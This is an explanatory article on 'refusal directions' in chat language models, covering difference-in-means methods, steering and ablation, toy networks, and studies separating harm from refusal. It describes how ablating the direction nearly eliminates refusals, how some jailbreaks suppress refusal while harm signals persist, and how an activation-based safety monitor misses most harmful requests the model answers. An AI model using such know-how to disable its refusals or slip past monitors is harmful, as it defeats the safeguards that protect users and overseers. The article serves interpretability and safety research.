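# Refusal directions in language models: readouts of harm concepts or free-standing switches

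## What a refusal direction is and how it is found

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. They typically won't explain how to build a bomb, for example. Developers instill this behavior in post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. In 2024, researchers reported that one pattern of internal activity, called the refusal direction, controls much of this behavior in many openly available models. The models almost stopped refusing when the researchers removed the pattern, and refused even harmless requests, such as one for a list of book titles, when they added it.

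It is fairly clear what the pattern does, but not what it represents. It might encode the model's classification of a request as harmful, or it might be a trigger that training attached to whatever cues happened to predict refusal. The answer affects, for example, whether engineers could use the pattern to detect harm and whether a mistaken refusal means that the model misclassified the request as harmful.

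### The residual stream and the directions in it

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, kept at each token position in a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final vector.

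Inside a layer, attention heads take information from the vector at one token and add it to the vector at a later one. Refusal depends on this. In a request about a bomb, for example, the word "bomb" comes several tokens before the answer starts, so attention has to carry the relevant information forward. Chat models also wrap each user message in a fixed template, a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Researchers often measure at these tokens because the model has by then processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

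The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. A single number seldom means anything by itself, so many researchers work from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. If $r$ is a direction (a vector of length 1) and $x$ is the residual stream at some position, the projection $x \cdot r$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$, and so how strongly the concept is present. According to a second hypothesis, superposition, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

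If that is right, a model holds a great many concept directions that nobody has listed. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations $x$ as a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction from a large dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction on a given token. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The dictionary entries are called features, and people interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm, deception and dangerous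 content. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be undescribed. Templeton and colleagues also cautioned that a model can have a feature for lies without lying. Similarly, a feature for dangerous content does not show that the model uses that feature when it refuses.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

For a concept that researchers have already picked out, there is a simpler method. They collect $n$ prompts that have the property and $n$ that lack it, record the residual stream at the same layer and position for each, and subtract one average from the other. This is the difference in means:

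$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{with}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{without}} x, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The second step scales the result to length 1. A standard classifier would also produce a direction, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a reason to prefer the difference in means. A classifier is trained to separate the two groups as well as possible, which tilts its direction away from any other concept that overlaps with the target. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference in means classified about as well as the alternatives, and its directions had more causal influence on the output.

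Two interventions then test what the direction does. Steering adds it to the residual stream while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Ablation subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\, r$$

As a toy example, suppose each activation has three numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (1, 4, 5) and (3, 2, 5), and two harmless prompts give (3, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 2). The averages are (2, 3, 5) and (2, 0, 1). Their difference is (0, 3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $r$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The projections onto $r$ are 6.4 and 5.2 for the harmful prompts and 0.6 and 1.0 for the harmless ones.

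Steering the harmless prompt (3, 1, 0) by adding $r$ with strength 5 gives (3, 4, 4), whose projection of 5.6 falls among the harmful ones. Ablating the direction from the harmful prompt (1, 4, 5) means subtracting 6.4 times $r$, which leaves (1, 0.16, −0.12), with a projection of zero. Neither operation changes the first number, which might encode the topic of the request.

### One direction in thirteen models

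Current research on refusal directions began with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from public test collections such as AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used 128 of each kind to compute the averages and set aside another 32 of each to choose among the results.

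Each layer yields a separate difference in means at each template position, so Arditi and colleagues had to choose one. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidates. They scored each candidate by how much ablating it lowered the model's tendency to open with a refusal on harmful prompts, and took the best one that met three conditions. Adding it to harmless prompts had to induce refusal, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may do little more than raise the odds of a stock opening word. For Llama-3 8B, they selected the direction from layer 12 at the marker that closes the user's turn.

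They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every position. This reduced Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful test prompts from 0.95 to 0.01. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Both effects held across all 13 models.

The direction is "necessary and sufficient" for refusal in the sense that the models hardly ever refused the harmful test prompts when it was removed, and refused prompts they would normally answer when it was added. A smaller experiment by Arditi and Obeso in 2023 had shown that a component can be sufficient without being necessary. In *Refusal mechanisms*, they described six attention heads in Llama-2 7B. When they copied the outputs of these heads from a harmful prompt into the run on a harmless one, the model refused, at least once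 they had doubled the strength. But when they removed the same heads on harmful prompts, the model still refused. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, the team picked its directions only for their ability to remove refusal, and the same directions also induced it.

One direction can control refusal of harmful requests, but later work has found that it is not the only one that can. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), even five dimensions do not fully capture refusal outside safety.

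### Why the experiment leaves the meaning open

Ablation and steering show how a direction affects what happens downstream, but not what activates it. Similarly, cutting a wire in a fire alarm keeps the bell silent and running a current through it makes the bell ring, but neither test shows whether the wire is connected to a smoke sensor or a pull handle.

Arditi and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. This was sensible for their purpose, since such cases would blur the averages used to find a direction meant to control refusal. But the remaining two sets differed both in whether the prompts were harmful and in whether the model refused them, and the dropped prompts might have shown which difference the direction represents.

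| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | in the harmful set | dropped |
| **Harmless request** | dropped | in the harmless set |

In the toy example, suppose that the second number records how harmful the request is, and the third whether the model is about to refuse. The direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) then mixes the two, but the four activations alone can't show this. Data for the missing cells of the table would separate harm from refusal. If harmless requests that the model refuses averaged (2, 0, 5), subtracting the harmless average of (2, 0, 1) would leave (0, 0, 4), which is refusal alone. If harmful requests that the model answers averaged (2, 3, 1), the same subtraction would leave (0, 3, 0), which is harm alone.

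Marks and Tegmark faced the same problem when looking for a truth direction. In their statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated with the probability the model assigned to the text (0.85 in LLaMA-2-70B), so a direction found from those statements alone could be tracking probability. They added the same statements with "not" inserted, which reversed the correlation to −0.63. A direction that separates true from false statements in both sets is much less likely to be a direction for probable text. Harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers can be used in the same way to distinguish a direction for refusal from one for harm.

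In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected prompts for all four cells and found separate directions for harm and for refusal. In a talk on the work, they asked whether the usual difference between refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones encodes harmfulness, refusal or a mix. Joad and colleagues provide one measure of how much the choice of cells matters. The cosine between the standard direction and one from benign prompts that the model wrongly refuses was about 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This suggests that harm contributes a good deal to the standard contrast, but benign prompts that trigger a refusal tend to have odd wording and may differ from ordinary ones in other ways too.

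The wording of induced refusals is suggestive, but it doesn't settle whether a refusal direction represents harm or only triggers refusal. In the April 2024 preview, Gemma 7B, steered along its refusal direction, declined to list five books on machine learning because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". In the 2023 experiment, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still wrote about pies, so it still understood the topic. The intervention may have made the models represent books and pies as harmful, but a model trained on refusals that mention harm would produce the same sentences once anything pushed it into refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) leaves the same doubt. It reports that adding the harmful-minus-normal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT raised the frequency of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens in refusals of prompts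 about the model itself, while random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The direction clearly encodes something about the style of safety refusals, but it is harder to tell from vocabulary whether it also encodes a judgment about the request.

Researchers still use the original method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes the difference in means between 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts, so its refusal direction has the same ambiguity between harmfulness and refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) instead sorts 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts by whether the model consistently refuses or consistently complies. These two groups differ less in harmfulness than AdvBench and Alpaca prompts do, but they probably still differ, because the prompts a model answers are likely to be milder.

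Arditi and Obeso changed how they described the signal. In 2023 they thought it was a "harmfulness feature" that the model computes from the task and then uses to shape its reply. By April 2024 the larger team made no claim about what its directions represent, and said they might represent harm, danger or nothing interpretable. A footnote compared the direction to a "high-level action feature", which triggers a behavior lasting many tokens. The full paper kept the name "refusal direction" and said that the direction's meaning remains unclear.

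Those descriptions correspond roughly to two hypotheses. The first is that the refusal direction is a readout, which passes on earlier layers' detection of harm to the layers that produce the reply. Changing the model's representation of how harmful a request is, with the wording held fixed, would then change the projection onto the direction to match. The second is that the direction is a switch, a trigger for refusing that post-training built or strengthened and connected to whatever features of the training prompts predicted that a refusal was wanted. The direction itself would then represent only refusal, and harm would be one of the features that trigger it, perhaps the most common, alongside particular words, topics or formats.

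## What "stored separately from the world model" can mean in a network of shared features

Whether refusal is a readout or a switch is a small instance of an older question about what happens to an artificial agent's goal when the concepts that define it change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent later switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that matches the old idea of an atom, leaving it unclear what the goal requires. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, after the agent's ontology, the set of states and objects it uses to model its environment.

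Sometimes the goal can be carried over to the new model. If $U$ gives the value of each state in the old model, and $\varphi$ translates states of the new model into states of the old one, then $U(\varphi(\text{state}))$ gives values in the new model. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then learns that it has five. A computer search looked for the translations that let each model best predict the other's behavior. It matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle locations, so the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because inputs are only a proxy for what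 the programmers care about.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes the same difficulty for human values. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a stranger is really happy. These are variables in a person's model of the world, and an AI with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to them. *Natural Latents* (2025) later gave conditions that guarantee a variable in one model can be translated into another. In the exact case, you can work out the variable from either of two parts of the data, and the parts are independent once you know it. The temperature of a gas in a tank roughly meets these conditions. You can estimate it from either half of the tank, and once you know it, the details of one half are almost no help in predicting the other.

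Refusal is much simpler than a system of values, but we can ask of both whether they are stored separately from the world model. Suppose a model represents a substance as harmless, and further training teaches it that the substance is a poison. If the refusal direction is a readout of harm, the model should start refusing requests to slip someone the substance, without any new training on refusals. If the direction is a switch attached to particular words or topics, the model's refusals should not change. We might then say that refusal is stored separately from the world model, but it isn't obvious what "separately" means inside a transformer.

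### Why literal separation is not available

A conventional program can keep its goals in one file and its knowledge in another. A transformer has no such division. Because the residual stream is a running sum, its projection onto a refusal direction $r$ at layer $\ell$ is a sum too:

$$x^{(\ell)} \cdot r = e \cdot r + \sum_{k<\ell} o_k \cdot r$$

Here $e$ is the token's original vector and $o_k$ is what layer $k$ added. Researchers usually measure refusal at the template tokens, which are the same for every prompt, so $e \cdot r$ is the same too. Any difference between a request about bombs and one about pies must therefore come from the outputs $o_k$. Each layer computes its output from what is already in the stream, so the difference ultimately comes from the words of the prompt.

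The only exception would be something that never varies, such as a constant that one layer adds every time. A constant might make a model more cautious in general, but it couldn't make the model refuse one request and answer another.

The residual stream also has too few dimensions for every neuron to have its own. Neurons are simple units that respond to patterns in the stream at a single token, and each layer has thousands of them alongside its attention heads. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers typically have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Layers can still send each other information in different subspaces. The weights that produce refusal may well be in a few components, but those components respond to features that the rest of the network also uses.

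### Five weaker claims

"Stored separately" could still mean at least five things, and each calls for a different measurement.

"Stored separately" can mean that harm and refusal have different directions. Several groups have measured the cosine between these directions and found values close to zero. However, the angle between two directions doesn't show whether the projection onto one depends on the projection onto the other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that projections onto two perpendicular directions can still be statistically dependent. For example, if every activation has length 1, a projection near 1 on one direction forces the projection on any perpendicular direction to be near 0.

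Separation could also mean that the harm and refusal signals appear in different parts of the network. Researchers check this by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations at every layer and token position to find where each signal first becomes readable. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, while the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal keeps growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. But a refusal signal that was a readout of harm would follow the same pattern, because each layer can only use information from earlier layers. Finding the signals in different places therefore doesn't show that refusal is independent of harm detection.

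Causal independence is the stronger claim that changing only how harmful the model represents a request to be leaves the projection onto the refusal direction the same. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* calls two directions "representationally independent" if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because, although ablating one doesn't affect the other at the same point in the network, later layers can mix them. The researchers found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the standard difference in means, and ablating either of the two on harmful prompts weakened the other in later layers. They also found directions that passed by adding a penalty for mutual influence to the search. Those were all pairs of refusal directions, but the same test would work for a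 harm direction and a refusal direction.

A fourth possibility is that you can remove either function without damaging the other. Neuroscientists test for this with a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the idea to subspaces instead of neurons, since two functions can occupy separate subspaces even when every neuron contributes to both. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports such a result for two types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Ablating one direction selectively reduced refusals of harmful requests, and ablating another selectively reduced refusals of questions about the model itself.

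Only half of a double dissociation helps to tell whether refusal is a readout of harm or a separate switch. If a model still recognizes harm after researchers ablate its refusal direction, that fits both hypotheses, because removing a readout would also leave the harm concept intact. Ablating the harm concept and checking whether refusal survives is more informative. Even a complete double dissociation can mislead, at least in recordings of brain activity. According to *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014), two regions with opposite patterns of activity might both follow a single process, if their activity rises and falls at different points on the same scale. Adding another experimental factor makes this explanation much harder to defend.

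Finally, the model might learn the concept of harm in pretraining and the refusal direction in post-training. Researchers can probe checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see when each becomes readable. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one such study, in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining.

Researchers can also compare a base model with the chat model made from it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of refusal, declining to answer questions about made-up entities such as the country of "Norlandia". In Gemma 2-2B, the cosine between a direction that detects such entities and a direction that produces refusals was 0.1197 before post-training and 0.1200 after. Both directions came from the model's output weights, so this mostly shows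 that post-training hardly changed those weights. The activations did change, with made-up entities scoring 23.2 lower than real ones on the detection direction in the base model and 49.8 higher in the chat model.

A refusal direction built during post-training could still be a readout rather than a switch, if post-training connected it to a concept of harm the model already had.

### Two toy networks

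Causal independence is the claim closest to the question of whether refusal reads out harm. Two very small networks show how relying on cosines can lead to the wrong answer to that question.

Two vectors describe what a neuron-like unit does. Its read vector $w$ is the direction it responds to, and its write vector $v$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream in response. With a threshold $b$, the unit's effect is

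$$x' = x + \max(0,\; w \cdot x - b)\, v$$

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first records how harmful a request is, the second is the refusal signal, and the third records alarming words such as "kill". Their directions are $h$ = (1, 0, 0), $r$ = (0, 1, 0) and $s$ = (0, 0, 1). Each network refuses when the second number is above zero. It has one unit, which writes along $r$ when its input exceeds 0.5.

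In the harm-reading network, the unit's read vector is $h$. A harmful request in calm language enters as (2, 0, 0). The unit computes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and adds 1.5 times $r$, giving (2, 1.5, 0), so the model refuses. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program enters as (0, 0, 2). The unit adds nothing, so the model answers. Harm alone determines whether this network refuses, even though the cosine of $h$ and $r$ is 0.

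In the cue-reading network, the unit's read vector is $s$. This model answers the calm harmful request and refuses to help with the frozen program. Suppose a researcher looks for its refusal direction using harmful prompts that all contain alarming words and harmless prompts that contain none. The harmful prompts enter as (2, 0, 2) on average and leave as (2, 1.5, 2), while the harmless ones stay at (0, 0, 0). The difference in means is (2, 1.5, 2), which has a length of about 3.20. Its cosine with $h$ is 2/3.20, or 0.62.

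Harm has no effect on refusal in this network, and the substantial apparent overlap between them comes entirely from the choice of prompts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the same point about probes. A direction can predict a concept well because it picks up something correlated with that concept, even if another direction changes the model more effectively.

The difference in means would also pass the usual causal tests. Adding it to an average harmless prompt raises the refusal signal from 0 to 1.5, and ablating it from an average harmful prompt lowers the signal from 1.5 to 0.

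The harm-reading network gives the same results on these prompts. Its unit also turns (2, 0, 2) into (2, 1.5, 2), so a researcher could not tell the two networks apart by analyzing the recorded activations. The researcher has to separate harm from alarming words, either with new prompts or by ablating one of these two features before the unit reads the stream.

| | Harm-reading network | Cue-reading network |
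|---|---|---|
| Cosine of harm direction and refusal direction $r$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of harm direction and difference in means | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Refusal signal, harmful request in calm language | 1.5 | 0 |
| Refusal signal, harmless request with alarming words | 0 | 1.5 |
| Refusal signal, harmful and alarming request, harm ablated | 0 | 1.5 |
| Refusal signal, harmful and alarming request, alarming words ablated | 1.5 | 0 |

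### Why the read vector matters more

Both networks write the same vector, $r$, and differ only in what they read. Like these units, real neurons often write in a direction quite different from the one they read. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the read and write directions of neurons in 12 models. Each neuron in these models has two read vectors, and in Llama-3.2-3B about 75% of neurons write in a direction whose cosine with both is below 0.5 in absolute value. One neuron of this type in OLMo-7B responds when the text calls for a place word, and makes the word "there" more likely. The cutoff is loose, and many of these neurons write partly along a direction they read. Still, a low cosine between a component's read and write directions is normal and doesn't suggest that the two are unrelated.

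You can't tell from a write vector alone which read vector goes with it. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) noted that shuffling which write vector goes with which read vector doesn't change any statistic of the write vectors alone, although the network may now compute something different. They also shuffled the write vectors partway through training and then continued training. The write vectors changed to fit their new read vectors, while the read vectors stayed as they were.

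Steering along $r$ bypasses the read vectors altogether, which is why it can't show what normally triggers refusal.

Reading and writing also differ mathematically. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a vector you add to activations and a vector you use to measure them are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. They behave differently when you change coordinates, so comparing them by cosine also requires choosing how to measure angles.

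In the harm-reading network, for example, suppose you add each activation's second number to its first. The harm direction is still (1, 0, 0), but the refusal direction becomes (1, 1, 0), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. If you also change the unit's read vector to (1, −1, 0), it responds to the same prompts as before, and the model refuses the same requests. Real transformers normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it, which rules out most rewritings like this one, so cosines are better defined there than in the toy network, but they still don't show what causes what.

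Experiments on real models also suggest that cosines are a poor guide to causal effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found directions for seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in four chat models, then steered along each direction and measured the effect on the other six behaviors at seven depths in each model. Across all 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine of two directions and the effect of steering along one on the other's behavior was 0.29. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04. The cosine therefore weakly predicted whether steering would increase or decrease another behavior, and barely predicted the size of the change.

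In all four chat models that Galeone and colleagues tested, the cosine between the direction for detecting made-up entities and the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20. Despite this similarity, Gemma 2-2B made up answers about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.2-1B always refused. The researchers also built two detection directions for Gemma that both separated real from made-up entities almost perfectly, even though the cosine between them was only 0.11. Because so many detection directions are possible, a low cosine between one of them and the refusal direction is weak evidence that the model's refusals don't depend on detection.

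They nevertheless took the Llama result as strong evidence that detecting and refusing are separate computations, reasoning that Llama's refusals could not run through a detection direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. This doesn't follow, because a unit can read one direction and write a perpendicular one, as the unit in the harm-reading network does. Llama also answered questions about real entities and refused those about made-up ones, so its refusals must have depended on some information about which entities were real, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledged.

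Finding the components that write along the refusal direction and working out what they read is therefore more useful. Comparing their read vectors with a harm direction is a start, but it isn't enough. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two read vectors are nearly perpendicular and yet seem to check for the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Testing whether a component responds to harm requires varying harm while holding fixed whatever usually occurs with it.

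The answer may also be a matter of degree. If the toy unit's read vector were (0.8, 0, 0.6), the calm harmful request would produce a refusal signal of 1.1, and the question about the frozen program would produce one of 0.7. The model would refuse both, and its refusal direction would be partly a readout of harm and partly a response to a word.

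## Evidence that harm and refusal have different directions

Arditi and colleagues had dropped harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues used both kinds of prompt to separate harm from refusal in real models. They measured activations at two tokens in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

### Two tokens and four groups of prompts

One of the two tokens is the last token of the user's instruction, and the other is the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting that the chat template adds after the instruction. At both, the model has processed the whole request. Zhao and colleagues compared them because the models refused harmful requests significantly less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This suggests that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens. The evidence is weak, though,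 because removing them also gives the model a prompt format that was rare in post-training.

They then collected plain requests for all four groups. None contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones each form a cluster of activations with an average, or center, $c$. For a prompt from either of the other two groups, the position of its activation $x$ relative to these centers can be summarized as

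$$s(x) = \cos(x, c_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, c_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the prompt looks more like the refused harmful requests. For a harmful request that the model answers, the score should be positive if the activations at this token mainly represent harm and negative if they mainly represent refusal. For a harmless request that the model refuses, the signs should be reversed.

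The two tokens gave opposite results:

| | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request that the model answers** | nearer the refused harmful requests | nearer the answered harmless requests |
| **Harmless request that the model refuses** | nearer the answered harmless requests | nearer the refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore seem to cluster by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at neighboring tokens, including every template token after the instruction. The last instruction token was the only one where both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all the models. This locality is a little surprising, and it makes the result depend heavily on the choice of token.

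Zhao and colleagues pointed out another explanation for the clusters at the last template token. The activations there might still represent harm, but incorrectly. If a model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the request's activation will fall among those of the harmless prompts and the model will answer it, which is the same pattern a refusal signal would produce. The result at the last instruction token is some evidence against this explanation, since the same model classified the same requests correctly there, a few tokens earlier. But its representation of harm could have changed between the two tokens.

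*HARC* (2026) describes the harm direction as the same difference in means that Arditi and colleagues used, but taken at the last instruction token instead of a template token. This difference excludes refusal only if the refusal signal has not yet formed at that earlier token. The clusters suggest that it mostly hasn't, which is the main reason to call this a harm direction.

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction in that model separated harmful from harmless prompts, with averages about five standard deviations apart. However, when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations and measured both directions at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, because the two contrasts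 used overlapping prompts. The low value therefore depends on measuring refusal further downstream. A low cosine also doesn't show that refusal is independent of harm, since even perpendicular directions can influence each other through later layers.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A single harm direction is therefore an average over several kinds of harm. One refusal signal computed from many harm concepts would produce this pattern, but so would a free-standing switch with many triggers.

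### The reply inversion task

Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone. They needed a task in which representing a request as harmful would lead a model to do something other than refuse.

The reply inversion task turns a request into a question about harm. For example, a request for how to make a cake becomes a statement that a user wants to make a cake, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, in which harmful requests lead to negative words such as "Sorry" and harmless ones lead to helpful replies that begin with words such as "Certainly".

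The two directions should now have opposite effects. If a direction makes the model represent a request as more harmful, adding it to the cake prompt should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If a direction only pushes the model toward refusing, it should favor "No" regardless of the request. Zhao and colleagues illustrated the results with a harmless and a harmful example:

| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Answer with steering |
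|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | add harm direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | subtract harm direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | add refusal direction | No |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The last row is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that made the request seem more harmful would have reinforced "Certainly". So the refusal direction doesn't mainly carry the model's answer to whether a request could cause harm.

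This still doesn't show whether refusal is a readout or a switch, because both hypotheses predict that steering along the refusal direction will leave the model's judgment of harm unchanged. Running a current through a fire alarm's wire doesn't create smoke, even if the wire leads from a smoke sensor. In the harm-reading toy network, harm alone determines whether the network refuses, but adding the refusal direction $r$ still leaves the number for harm unchanged.

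Adding the harm direction to ordinary, harmless requests is a more relevant test. It caused refusals, as expected if refusal is a readout of harm. But the direction might also contain cues that usually accompany harm. In the cue-reading toy network, the average input is (2, 0, 2) for harmful prompts and (0, 0, 0) for harmless ones, so the difference measured before the unit acts would be a "harm direction" made of equal parts harm and alarming words. Adding that difference to a harmless prompt would trigger a refusal through the alarming words. It would also raise the number for harm, so a model that answered the inversion question from that number would switch to "Certainly". The network would pass both tests even though its refusals don't depend on harm.

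A reader raised a different objection in an online discussion of the work. Most of the experiments measured the refusal rate as the share of replies that contained stock phrases such as "Sorry", but the inversion task, as the researchers confirmed, used the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the direction may not control refusal as such.

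The researchers largely accepted this. They replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by making the model output words it learned to use in refusals. They expected mixed results if the prompt didn't specify the two possible answers, with the model sometimes declining and sometimes giving an answer similar to "No".

On this account, the direction might represent something closer to "begin with a negative word" than to "decline this request". It could still control ordinary refusals, because a reply that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. The standard method for choosing a direction could favor one like this. Arditi and colleagues scored candidates by the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the total probability the model assigned to a few tokens that typically begin refusals, such as "I" in Gemma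 models. A direction that affected only the opening would score well, although they excluded the last fifth of the layers to reduce this risk.

The harm direction's effect on judgments has also been hard to reproduce in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson ran a version of the inversion task and found that steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Strong enough steering in any direction can change a one-word answer, so a later experiment compared the harm direction in Llama with random directions of the same length. The harm direction reversed no judgments in that experiment and moved the replies slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore based the causal claim on the Qwen result. This weakens the Llama evidence but doesn't refute the original experiments, which used different models and possibly different steering strengths.

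### Harm signals that outlast refusal

If harm and refusal are different signals, a model should sometimes represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal remained high for some types of jailbreak. These jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing refusal without changing the model's representation of how harmful the request is.

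They used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether its activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained specifically to classify unsafe content. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. Across jailbreak types, it performed similarly to Llama Guard or better. It also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.

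These results show that information about harm is often available when the model wrongly refuses or complies, but they don't rule out that refusal uses it. Something else in the prompt could outweigh the harm signal, or the signal could be strong enough for a detector to pick up but too weak to trigger a refusal.

A later test suggests that weak signals are part of the explanation. Karne (2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*) rebuilt Latent Guard for Gemma-4-31B, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to define the clusters and averaging the scores over several layers. Karne set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested it on 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The detector caught 66% of the indirect versions that Gemma refused but only 24% of those that Gemma answered. For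 the direct versions, it caught 78% of those refused and 28% of those answered.

Latent Guard was therefore least reliable on the requests where it would have been most useful. Its score still ranked harmful requests above benign ones fairly well, so the activations contained some information about harm even when the model answered. But the requests that Gemma answered generally had weaker harm signals than those it refused, so it remains possible that a model sometimes answers a harmful request because it represents the request as less harmful than it is.

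In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They found that the training changed the models' behavior but had minimal impact on their internal representation of harmfulness.

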